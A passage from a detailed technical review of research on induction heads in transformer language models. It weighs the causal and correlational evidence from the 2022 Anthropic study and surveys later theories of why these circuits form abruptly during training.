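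The 34 models were not independent trials. All models with the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could in principle have made many of them change together. But small models trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way, and the one-layer models read the same text as the deeper ones without changing. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) later added evidence from outside Anthropic in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They trained their own models with the GPT-2 architecture and also examined Pythia, a family of openly released models with public snapshots. In both, a sudden rise in prefix-matching scores preceded an improvement in in-context learning, measured by loss at different positions. This happened after about 64 million tokens in their GPT-2 models and about 2 billion in Pythia. The timing depended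 on the number of weight updates as well as the amount of text, and Aoyama and colleagues later tried to predict it.

Olsson and colleagues write that the window does not appear to correspond to any scheduled change in training settings. But in the small models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, and their phase change falls at approximately 1 to 3 billion. The paper's technical description acknowledges this overlap. This warm-up cannot be a sufficient cause, since the one-layer models were trained in the same way and had no bump. However, the observational data do not rule out that it affected when the phase change began. The reduction in weight decay came too late to matter for these models.

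For the large models, the main weakness is the spacing of the snapshots. The number of steps doubles from one snapshot to the next, so one falls at 2.15 billion tokens, the next at 4.3 billion or later, and the one after that beyond 8 billion. The stated window of 2.5 to 5 billion therefore contains at most one snapshot of each full-scale model. If the heads formed and the token-loss difference rose between the same two snapshots, the two changes could have been more than a billion tokens apart, and the data could not show which came first. In the small models, about 40 snapshots cover the range from 1 to 3 billion tokens. The close match in timing is therefore well established for models of up to six layers, but much less so for the larger models that the paper's broader claim is about.

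The most serious alternative explanation is a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to compose heads in different layers. Induction heads need this ability, but so would many other mechanisms. If several of them form at once, induction heads could be the most recognizable of them without being responsible for most of the improvement. The one-layer models help against the other objections but not this one, because they cannot compose attention heads at all and so would show no phase change under either explanation. The separation of the loss curves at the bump doesn't distinguish the explanations either, since it would also occur if the deeper models were only then starting to benefit from their additional layers.

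Later studies found that other things do change around the same point in training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using an estimate of how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then began to use token positions and learned common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the next stage and induction heads in the one after that, followed by an improvement in in-context learning, again measured by loss. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages, which partly makes up for the use of single runs in 2022. In this model, the improvement came with the induction heads rather than with the first sign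 of cooperation between layers, if previous-token heads count as such a sign. But a two-layer model without MLPs has little room for the competing mechanisms that a large model might develop.

Aoyama and Wilcox point to one candidate in more realistic models. Early in training, some heads begin to attend along grammatical relations, for example from a word to the verb it depends on, and the model's score on a grammar test improves soon afterwards. They treat these heads and induction heads as signs of the same transition. The grammatical heads might also help a model use its context, in which case they would account for some of the improvement in the window. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, considered the evidence for induction heads robust but called their overlap with the change in the loss an "interesting coincidence". More snapshots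 would settle the order of events but not the cause. To test the cause, researchers had to change when the heads could form, or remove them, and see whether the token-loss difference changed too.

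## 2022: Tests of cause and the inference to large models

Olsson and colleagues tested the causal link by changing the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and by removing heads from trained models. Both tests covered only small models, so the researchers based their case for large models on examples and analogy.

### Smeared keys

An induction head normally relies on an earlier head to put the previous token into its keys. The researchers removed this requirement by mixing each position's key with the key of the position before it, which they called a "smeared key". For each head h, the new key at position j is

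k̃ʰⱼ = σ(αʰ) kʰⱼ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kʰⱼ₋₁

Here αʰ is a single number learned in training, and the logistic function σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key. The values are not mixed, so a head that finds a match still copies the token at the attended position.

The weight σ(α) determines how much attention the head can give to the right position. Suppose that in a context of 100 tokens, a query scores 10 against the key of its own token and 0 against every other key. With σ(α) = 0.1, the token after the earlier occurrence scores 9, while the earlier occurrence and the current position score 1 each. Softmax then gives the right position about 99% of the attention. With σ(α) = 0.5, all three positions score 5 and get about 27% each. Smearing therefore makes induction possible in a single layer, but the model still has to learn a suitable weight and matching queries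 and keys. The lower bound that Sanford and colleagues later proved for one-layer transformers does not cover this design, because in their communication game Bob's markers would affect the keys at Alice's positions, and she could not add up her terms without knowing those markers.

Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, the phase change should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys and might come earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

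The one-layer model with smeared keys went through a phase change, while its control, an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way, did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its control. The researchers report that the formation of induction heads moved together with the rise in the token-loss difference. They extend the result to "two-layer and larger models" in one sentence, but present smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

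The one-layer result is more convincing than the two-layer result because it concerns whether the change happens at all. It is also the closest thing in the 2022 study to a prediction that could plainly have failed. The two-layer result is a shift in timing, and the study didn't repeat the runs to measure how much the timing varies by chance. The researchers had also said only that the change "perhaps might" come earlier, so a failure would have been weak evidence against the hypothesis.

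The experiment also shows that the improvement does not require composing heads in different layers, since a one-layer model improves once induction is possible by other means. This bears on the concern that the phase change is the point at which a model learns such composition. In an ordinary deep model, however, composition could still produce other useful mechanisms at the same time as induction heads.

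Smeared keys could also affect more than induction, because they give every head information about pairs of adjacent tokens. A head might learn, for instance, to respond to "York" differently after "New". Some of the improvement in the one-layer model could come from such uses, and the timing alone can't show how much. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning. They added that larger models might have other mechanisms, and that the mechanism might change later in training.

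### Removing heads one at a time

The second test was ablation. The researchers removed one head at a time from each snapshot of the small models and measured the loss on 10,000 texts, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. They considered ablation by far their strongest evidence where it was available.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of the full-scale models because they would have required too much computation. It estimates that a full set of ablations takes about 10,000 times as much computation for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, since the model has more heads and each run needs more computation. The 40-layer model has 1,600 heads, so ablating each one at 14 snapshots would have taken 22,400 ablations. A much smaller experiment, ablating only the highest-scoring heads at the final snapshot, would have shown whether those heads contribute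 anything. Other researchers later ran ablations of this kind in large models.

The main results use pattern-preserving ablation, which is well justified in attention-only models. With the attention patterns fixed, the logits are, apart from a rescaling, the sum of one term for each path through the heads and one term that depends only on the current token. The current-token term cannot contribute to in-context learning, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Removing a head subtracts exactly the terms for paths through that head.

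From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads produced almost all of the token-loss difference in these models. The difference was nearly constant, but that alone would not have ruled out a later change of mechanism.

The researchers also checked whether removing a head reversed the particular changes that the phase change had brought. They took the losses on 10,000 tokens at the start and end of the phase change, calculated the difference for each token, and scaled the resulting list to length one. Call this list v. The score of a head is then

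v · (L_ablated − L_intact)

where the two L's are lists of losses on the same tokens with and without the ablation. Suppose there were only two tokens. During the phase change, the loss on a repeated name fell by 1.2 nats, and the loss on an unexpected name rose by 0.5. The length of this change is 1.3. If ablating a head raises the first loss by 0.6 and lowers the second by 0.25, the score is −0.65, which means the ablation has undone half the change.

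Induction heads had negative scores. This is more specific evidence than a fall in the token-loss difference, which almost any serious damage to the model could cause. A strongly negative score requires predictions to worsen on particular tokens and improve on particular others. The result also extends the "Mrs Potter" anecdote to thousands of texts. There was at least one exception. In the six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that formed in the second half of training had a similar effect, although it was not an induction head and the researchers could not say what it was.

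Ablating most of the other heads in these models increased the token-loss difference, which would suggest, oddly, that damage improves in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explained that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge or the context, so the context makes more of a difference when an ablation weakens the model's use of general knowledge. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token by 0.10 nats and at the 500th by 0.04. The model predicts worse at both positions, but the token-loss difference grows by 0.06. Interpreting a change in this measure therefore requires knowing how each loss changed.

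Single ablations can also understate the importance of heads that do the same job. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 10% without two induction heads, and each head adds 3 to its logit. With both heads, the probability is 98%. Removing one lowers it to 69% and raises the loss by 0.35 nats. Removing both lowers it to 10% and raises the loss by 2.28 nats. The two single ablations add up to 0.70 nats, less than a third of the effect of removing both. The researchers raised the same concern about the normalization step before the logits, which can rescale the remaining heads' outputs and hide the effect of removing one.

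Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because the effects of heads no longer add up even approximately. Ablating a head may change an MLP's typical input and disrupt its neurons even if the head had no meaningful role there, which would make the head look too important. An MLP might also use the outputs of two heads but work reasonably well with one, so each would look unimportant when ablated alone. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects were spread more evenly over the heads than in any other model, and in the six-layer one, one induction head had the opposite effect from the rest when ablated. The researchers concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but considered the evidence only suggestive for models with MLPs.

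### Induction heads that match more than tokens

Literal copying is unlikely to account for most of what a large model does with its context. An English sentence helps a model predict its French translation, for example, even though few words recur. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that circuits with the same mechanism as literal copying, or a similar one, match and complete patterns by similarity. If A* was followed by B* earlier in the text, and A is similar to A*, such a circuit predicts a token B that is similar to B*.

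They supported this with individual heads from their 13-billion-parameter model. These heads all pass the test on random tokens, so they are induction heads by the paper's definition, although they differ in how strongly they copy.

| Head | What it does on other text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | Continues repeated names and sentences | 0.75 | 0.89 |
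| Translation | Attends to the matching word in another language | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Template matching | Attends to earlier examples of the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The researchers tested the translation head on one sentence in English, French and German. As the model reads the French version, the head attends to the English word whose meaning should come next. Its attention moves roughly in step through the two sentences but jumps where the word order differs. On balance, the head directly raises the logit of the right translation, though it does not always do so.

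The test of the template head used lines of two words, a colon and a label, and the model had to predict the label. The first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and each of the four combinations had its own label from 0 to 3. For example, "June grape" was labelled 1 and "blue pear" 3. Over a range of similar problems, the head placed about 65% of its attention from the colons on the correct positions.

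For comparison, a head that matched only the current token would attend equally to all the earlier labels, because the current token is always a colon and every earlier label also follows a colon. With four equally frequent categories, about 25% of its attention would be on correct labels. The template head does much better, and it often skips lines that share a word with the current one but belong to another category. For instance, at "January bird" it attends mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird".

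The mechanism from the two-layer models could in principle do this. An induction head compares query and key vectors, which need not represent exact tokens. In a deep model, earlier layers may have given "January" and "April" similar representations, and likewise "bird" and "fish", so the same matching step would connect the two lines. The researchers considered two explanations for why such heads also copy random tokens. Literal copying might be a special case of a more general operation, as translating English into English is copying. Or the heads might copy literally when they read the token itself and match abstractly when they read the output of earlier layers. The researchers could not choose between these explanations because they had no way to reverse-engineer heads in models with MLPs.

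These examples show that a head can do both kinds of work, but not how much the model relies on such heads for translation or classification, since nobody removed them and measured the result. A model with 1,600 heads may have many others that contribute to the same tasks, including some that would fail the test on random tokens. The researchers chose these heads because they were interesting, and they rated this evidence as establishing only plausibility.

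### How the authors graded the evidence

Olsson and colleagues gave separate ratings for two claims, that induction heads account for some of a model's in-context learning and that they account for most of it. They also distinguished three kinds of model. Their summary table gives the rating of the strongest argument in each case:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
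| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and "strong" and "medium" do not correspond to statistical thresholds. The ratings in the left column seem fair. The circuit, the ablations and the smeared-key experiment all support the same conclusion, and there is no obvious alternative explanation. The only other candidates in a two-layer attention-only model are heads that copy earlier tokens regardless of what preceded them. One-layer models also have such heads but never show the improvement.

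The summary rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium", but the separate ratings are less favourable. The smeared-key experiment is rated as weak evidence, the abstract heads as plausibility, and the comparison with small models as analogy. There are no ablations of large models. The "medium" therefore rests entirely on the observation that induction heads and the token-loss difference rise at about the same time, which is weaker evidence for the full-scale models because their snapshots are widely spaced.

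### From small models to large ones

The remaining argument is that large models resembled small ones in every measurement Olsson and colleagues made on both. They asked where the change would occur if the mechanism were different above some size, and why it would not appear in any of the measurements.

The measurements may be too coarse to show whether large models use a different mechanism from small ones. The token-loss difference, for example, barely changes with model size. Ablation is the measurement best suited to detecting a change of mechanism, but there are no ablation results for large models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" warned against extrapolating over several orders of magnitude, since large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones.

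The alternative they found most compelling is again that other composed heads form at the same time as induction heads. This is more plausible in larger models, which have more heads to combine. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads that could work together, while the 40-layer model, with 40 heads per layer, has about 1.25 million. Above some size, the other composed heads could together contribute more to the improvement than induction heads do, and a large model would then show the same curves as a small one for a different reason.

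Smeared keys could help distinguish these explanations in a large model. They let induction heads form without an earlier head, but mechanisms that use more distant tokens would still need composition. Most of the improvement should therefore move earlier in training if induction heads cause most of it, whereas a large part should stay where it was if other composed heads do. The 2022 study did not include this experiment at the model sizes where the alternative matters.

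Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, trained a model similar to the smeared-key model at much larger sizes. Their design, developed at the AI company Baichuan, mixes both the keys and the values with those of the previous position. In a synthetic test, one layer of this design learned induction faster than two standard layers did. Models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters had lower training loss than standard models of the same size. Their average benchmark scores at the end of training were also higher, at 38.6 compared with 36.5 for the smaller model and 38.8 compared with 38.1 for the larger.

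Xu and colleagues took this as implicit support for the importance of induction heads in language modelling, but their results allow other readings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the modified 2.9-billion-parameter model scored 37.1% without examples and 40.9% with five, while the standard model scored 33.1% and 37.3%. Examples added 3.8 points in the modified model and 4.1 in the standard one, so the modified model's advantage did not come from making better use of them. Only 17 of its 128 sets of keys and values combined a key weighted towards the previous token with a value weighted towards the current one, as induction requires, which suggests that the modification had other uses too. The comparison of losses and benchmark scores also doesn't show when induction heads formed, so it cannot replace the missing test of timing.

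Olsson and colleagues also considered results from other groups that seemed to conflict with their hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) found that models predict better when the words in the context keep their order, which fits induction. But in some of their experiments, deleting every word except the nouns lowered the loss, even though this destroys most of the sequences an induction head could continue. Olsson and colleagues replied that this happened only when models were retrained on the altered text, and that the differences were small enough to be confused with variation between runs.

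### A modest claim and a strong one

Finding induction heads in a model of any size is almost enough to show that they contribute something to in-context learning, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and a head that continues repeated sequences will help to predict them. Researchers can still test this claim in a large model by removing the heads and checking whether any measure of in-context learning falls. The claim would fail this test only if other parts of the model fully made up for the loss, or if the heads had no effect on ordinary text.

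The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning is much riskier, and it needs a definition of "most". Ablating heads one at a time does not provide one, because the separate effects of heads with similar functions don't add up to their joint effect. Removing many induction heads together avoids that problem, but the result has to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of other heads, since removing any large enough set does some damage. The result also depends on whether the test includes only heads that copy random tokens or any circuit that matches by resemblance. The broader category is more likely to account for most in-context learning, but it is harder to identify and therefore harder to test.

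The answer may also depend on the measure, since induction heads could account for most of the token-loss difference and still contribute little to few-shot accuracy. Copying repeated names raises the token-loss difference, but the answers to few-shot tasks often appear nowhere in the prompt, so a head that only copies tokens cannot supply them. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference in their causal tests, and their evidence on few-shot tasks consisted of a few selected heads.

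## From 2022: Why induction heads form abruptly in small models

Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads form within a short stretch of training, but not why. The circuit that Elhage and colleagues described could just as well have improved gradually. Other researchers looked for the reason in synthetic tasks, where induction heads also form abruptly. In these tasks, the researchers control the data, and a two-layer network can solve the whole problem with one circuit.

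### Memorizing or using the context

A network that has memorized the right answers does not need to look them up in its context. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues built a task that a network could solve either way. They showed a 12-layer transformer a row of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one more character to label. The network could store the label of every character class in its weights, or it could find a character of the same class in the row and copy its label. The training data determined which it learned. Training favored copying when characters of one class came in clusters (called burstiness), when there were many classes, and when the examples of a class varied. Language has similar properties. For example, a surname may be missing from nearly every document but occur thirty times in one.

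Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these results in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers and a three-layer classifier. The network received eight item-label pairs and a query. The items were noisy copies of random class vectors, and there were 32 possible labels. Reddy measured few-shot accuracy on new classes, which the network could not have memorized. A separate memory test used familiar classes that were missing from the context, so copying could not help. More classes or more clustering raised few-shot accuracy and lowered accuracy on the memory test. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the nth most common class appears with frequency proportional to 1/n, the network memorized the most common classes and also learned to use the context.

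Reddy suggests that the network learns the two solutions, memorizing and copying, independently, and that once one has brought the loss close to zero, little gradient remains for the other. More classes slow down memorizing, and repeated items in the context speed up copying. This explains which solution a network ends up with, but not why copying appears so suddenly.

### A plateau followed by a drop

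The parts of an induction circuit depend on each other, and the simplest way to represent this is a product. Let a be the strength of the previous-token head and b the strength of the induction head's matching, and suppose the circuit works perfectly when ab = 1. A loss with this property is

loss = ½(1 − ab)²

If training follows the gradient continuously, with a learning rate of one, the two strengths change at the rates

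da/dt = b(1 − ab)  and  db/dt = a(1 − ab)

At the start, both strengths are small, say 0.01. Each grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because improving one head helps only to the extent that the other already works. Their product is 0.0001, so the loss has hardly moved from 0.5. But each strength speeds up the growth of the other, so the product grows exponentially well before the change is visible in the loss. Once the product is large enough, the loss falls quickly. It levels off as ab approaches 1, because the factor (1 − ab) approaches 0 and growth stops. If a and b start out equal, their product p follows the logistic equation dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), which gives an S-shaped curve.

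Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with three vectors, since they found three interacting parts in the circuit. For single numbers that all start at 0.01, the times are easy to work out:

| Strengths still to learn | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One (the others fixed at 1) | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Three | 98 | 2.0 |

The drop takes about the same time in every row. It looks abrupt in the last row because the wait before it is so long. Smaller starting values also lengthen the wait without changing the drop. Two strengths that start at 0.0001 need 8.1 units of time to reach a product of 0.1, then the same 2.2 to reach 0.9. If both start at exactly zero, neither ever changes, although a better solution exists. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle.

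If this explanation is right, supplying one part of the circuit ready-made should shorten the delay before induction heads form, and supplying all but one part should remove it.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues tested this directly with a task that presented two labelled characters and a query from the same class as one of them. They assigned the labels at random for every sequence, so the model could solve the task only by copying a label from the context. The loss of a two-layer attention-only transformer first plateaued at ln 2 (0.69 nats), where the model split its prediction evenly between the two labels in the context. This gives 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. The loss then dropped to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

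They then retrained the network while holding some of its activations at ideal values from the first training step onward, a method they call clamping. Clamping shows which part of the network delayed its training, whereas ablation shows what a trained network depends on. For these runs, they kept only one head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Loss during training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
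| Attention to the previous token | Similar to the above |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Smooth exponential |

The plateau disappears only when a single part is left to learn, as in the product model. Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: the first layer, matching queries to keys in the induction head, and copying the label to the output. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

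Separating the parts also explains some effects of the data. More character classes delayed the drop because they slowed the learning of matching, without affecting copying. More labels slowed only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models in the same way, but they did not test this on language.

The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them learned to behave somewhat like induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by one percentage point, to about 98%, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head on its own also reached 98%, so the other seven together were about as good as the best one. This redundancy makes the single-head ablations of 2022 hard to interpret. The extra heads still helped, because networks with only one head in the second layer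 solved the task equally well but took longer to learn it. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads that could each support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

### What the network learns during the plateau

Reddy's network went through a similar intermediate stage. Its few-shot accuracy climbed slowly from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8, as it learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context, and then it jumped. To explain both stages, Reddy reduced the network to three numbers. With N pairs in the context and M possible labels, the loss is

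loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = αe^β/(e^β + N)

Here β determines how strongly a label attends to the item before it in the first layer, α is how strongly the query matches that item, and ξ measures how well the classifier turns a label vector into the right output. The term with z describes confusion with the other labels in the context, and the term with z′ describes confusion with labels outside it.

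All three numbers start at zero, where the loss is ln M, or 3.47 nats for 32 labels. Only ξ has a gradient there, because α and β affect the loss only once ξ is above zero. As ξ grows, the network rules out labels absent from the context, and the loss moves towards ln N, or 2.08 nats. Meanwhile, the gradients on α and β increase. When β is zero, the first layer passes on only one ninth of α, so α = 9 gives y = 1, and about 15% of the query's attention goes to the right label. With a large β, the same α gives y = 9 and more than 99% of the attention. Because each softmax is nested inside the next, the loss drops more steeply in this model than in a plain product.

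In this account, the slow stage helps because it trains an output step that copying also needs. Reddy tested this by setting M equal to N, so that every label appeared in every context and picking a label from the context gave no advantage. This removes the z′ term from the equation and makes the starting point a saddle. The reduced network then learned to copy in only two of six training runs and settled on a worse solution in the other four. Likewise, the full network learned to copy reliably when M was larger than N, but not when they were equal.

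A partial solution can also get in the way. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains with two or three states. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context. If state i has occurred Nᵢ times with a successor, and j followed it cᵢⱼ times, the best estimate for k states is

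P(next is j | current is i) = (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(Nᵢ + k)

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and B followed six of the eight earlier A's. After another A, the estimated probability that B comes next is 7/10. To calculate such frequencies, an induction head has to attend to all the tokens that followed earlier A's, not just one of them.

The transformers first gave every state the same probability. They soon learned to predict each state by its overall frequency in the context, ignoring token order. Their loss stayed near the level this strategy achieves for a long time, then dropped to almost the best possible value as the induction head formed and the predictions began to follow the two-token frequencies. One-layer models never made this final drop. When the next state depended on two preceding tokens, the loss of a model with three heads per layer went through another plateau and another drop.

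To test whether the single-token solution caused the delay, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token frequencies were uninformative. The transformers then learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. But the change could also have made the two-token statistics easier to learn. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the final one.

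A reduced model with two sets of weights let them follow how the layers interact. The weights v determine how far back the first layer attends, and the weights W determine which tokens the second layer matches. Single-token prediction requires v to favour the current token and W to treat all tokens alike, while induction requires v to favour the previous token and W to match each token with itself. For two states and uniform starting weights, they proved that the first step of gradient descent moves W towards matching identical tokens but pushes v mostly towards the current token. The previous token gets the largest weight in v only after the second step, because the first layer has no useful gradient until the second layer has begun to match.

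This probably explains why Reddy and Edelman reached different conclusions about partial solutions. Picking a label from the context in Reddy's task trains a part that the final circuit keeps, whereas in Edelman's Markov task the network has to undo the first layer's preference for the current token.

The calculation also implies that, on the way to the solution, the first layer should come to attend more to tokens one, three or five positions back than to those two or four back, although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues looked for this pattern in full transformers and found it shortly before the second drop in the loss. Few theories of training would predict a preference for odd distances, whereas many are compatible with a drop in the loss.

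### From nineteen parameters to a waiting time

These reduced models leave out most of a network's weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in one setting, the omitted weights can't affect training. Its transformer has two attention layers and a linear output layer, and it keeps the output of each layer separate instead of adding them together. With vectors of length D, it has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64, but training moves them along only 19 directions, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or position vectors leaves their distribution unchanged. Under this symmetry, no particular item can affect the gradient differently from any other, so whole blocks of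 weights must change together.

In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and these correspond to Reddy's β, α and ξ. Training just these three gave almost the same loss curve, slightly faster. For this smaller system, Muşat and colleagues counted a part as formed once its number first reached 1/2, and proved how long that takes when the context holds N pairs:

T(output) = Θ(N)

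T(matching) = Θ(N²)

T(previous token) = Θ(N²)

Θ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets once N is large. The parts always form in the order given, so the whole circuit takes time proportional to N², and doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long. Experiments with the same model agreed with this quadratic law.

Unlike in the simple product model, training here can progress from a start at exactly zero, because a softmax with equal scores spreads attention evenly over the context. The resulting average contains the right label with a weight of roughly 1/N, which is enough to begin training the output. Learning to match also depends on the first layer having connected each label with its item. Untrained attention does this only weakly, so the gradient for matching is proportional to 1/N². Once the output and the matching work, the first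 layer learns quickly. A longer context weakens the initial signal and lengthens the plateau.

The theorem on timing makes stronger assumptions than the one on the 19 directions. All input vectors must be at right angles to each other, and the query must always refer to the last pair. Muşat and colleagues hypothesize that burstiness helps by shortening the effective length of the context, which would connect their result with Chan's.

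### A sudden change within one layer

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (*Phase Transitions in Attention*, June 2026) found a source of abruptness that does not depend on two attention layers interacting. They studied only the first half of the circuit, a single attention layer that learns to output the previous token at every position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights. To simplify the calculation, they considered only mixtures of two patterns: equal attention to all positions and attention only to the previous token.

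With softmax attention, each of these has its own minimum in the negative log-probability, which works like a landscape of hills and valleys. More training data make the previous-token valley deeper. At a critical amount of data it becomes the deeper of the two, and the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and here the term has its technical meaning. For sequences of L tokens and a fixed vocabulary, the critical number of training sequences grows as

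P* ~ L ln²L

By this formula, going from 25 to 50 tokens requires about three times as many sequences. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the network first learns to attend to everything equally and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Lavie and colleagues trained networks of both kinds with Adam, a standard optimizer, and the results agreed closely with the theory.

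In Lavie and colleagues' theory, the jump appears across networks trained on different amounts of data, not during the training of one network. They conclude that with softmax attention the change comes without warning, which is true in their landscape because the most probable pattern stays nearly uniform until the critical point. But a single training run can still show warning signs. In Reddy's experiments, few-shot accuracy regularly rose slowly before the jump. The theory also assumes very wide networks, unstructured random tokens, and a layer trained on its own with the correct outputs supplied. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model as the natural next step, since the induction head might change the nature of the transition.

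### Several phases, and copying that fades

All these tasks put the answer in the context. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, changed this by giving each item a different label in each of three tasks. The network saw four labelled items from one task and had to label a fifth that was not among them, so it had to work out which task it was dealing with. Few-shot accuracy rose in three steps:

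| Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | The query alone |
| About 75% | The query and the set of labels in the context |
| 100% | The query and the complete item-label pairs |

In the middle step, the labels in the context can help the model narrow down the answer even without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explained why with a simpler version that has two tasks and gives each item a unique label within a task. The query then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be right. With K items, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). If the model otherwise guesses between the two labels, its expected accuracy is 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. The measured accuracies matched these predictions.

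The final circuit joins each label to its item in the first layer, as a previous-token head would, but its second layer combines information from several pairs instead of retrieving one answer. When there was only one task and the context always contained the answer, the network again learned in a single abrupt change and formed an ordinary induction head. Abrupt learning therefore isn't specific to induction heads, and a single abrupt change is not the general rule.

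A second attention head made the steps in accuracy much less distinct, because the two heads developed different circuits in parallel. The attention patterns still changed sharply, so a smooth curve in a larger model may contain several sudden changes. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, the loss dropped abruptly even with eight heads, perhaps because their task had only one useful circuit to learn.

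Copying can also disappear later in training. In 2023, Singh and most of the same co-authors reported that a transformer learned to use its context, then lost this ability as training continued. As Reddy describes it, their network had 12 layers with eight heads each and a finite set of training data, and it could also solve the task by memorizing. Reddy saw no such decline in a two-layer network, and suggested that a larger network may slowly memorize the data and come to rely less on the context. Memorizing can apparently overtake copying much later, which complicates the idea of a race that ends once one solution has brought the loss down.

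The language models of 2022 showed no comparable decline, and their token-loss difference stayed near 0.4 nats until the end of training. New text keeps introducing names and phrases that no model could have memorized, which may be enough to preserve copying. However, a stable token-loss difference would not reveal a decline in copying on tasks that can also be solved by memorization.

### Natural text

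Language models learn many things at once, so their average loss keeps falling while an induction circuit is still too weak to matter. This hides the plateau before the drop, leaving only the loss bump visible. The 2022 smeared-key experiment offers some support for the product model on real text. Smeared keys supplied the previous-token step from the start, much as clamping does, and the phase change in the two-layer model came earlier.

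The order in which the parts form carries over less well to language models. In the theory of Muşat and colleagues, attention to the previous token comes last, but in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, previous-token heads formed one stage before induction heads. This is probably because knowing the previous token helps with common phrases in ordinary text, so these heads are useful before induction heads form. In the synthetic tasks, they are useful only to induction heads. Natural text may therefore supply one of the factors early, which would shorten the wait for induction heads. Reddy also mentions that many language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, which could partly align the output from the beginning and make the slow first stage unnecessary.

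*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives evidence against the idea that language models learn induction suddenly because they happen to come across especially suitable text. It estimates how much each training sample contributed to the induction heads, and finds the influential samples spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores jump. In one experiment, the researchers took the influential samples from the 100 steps in which the heads formed and replaced them with influential samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements also worked better than random samples. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. These results fit the product model, which describes a process that builds up long before it becomes visible.

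None of these theories predicts how much natural text a model needs to form induction heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models with about a billion active parameters, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens of DCLM, a collection of web text, but only about 6 billion tokens of the Pile, an older and more mixed collection. Calculating these numbers from the synthetic results would require knowing how strong the first faint signal for induction is in each collection, which nobody has measured.

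## From 2022: Recurrent, state-space and modified architectures

The theories of abrupt learning all describe attention layers, which some newer language models lack. There is good evidence that these models can still continue a repeated sequence, predicting B after "A B … A" as the transformers of 2022 did. There is fairly good evidence that they use the same algorithm, which joins each token to its predecessor and then looks up the current token among the stored pairs. The evidence that they acquire the ability as abruptly during training is weak.

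### A memory of fixed size

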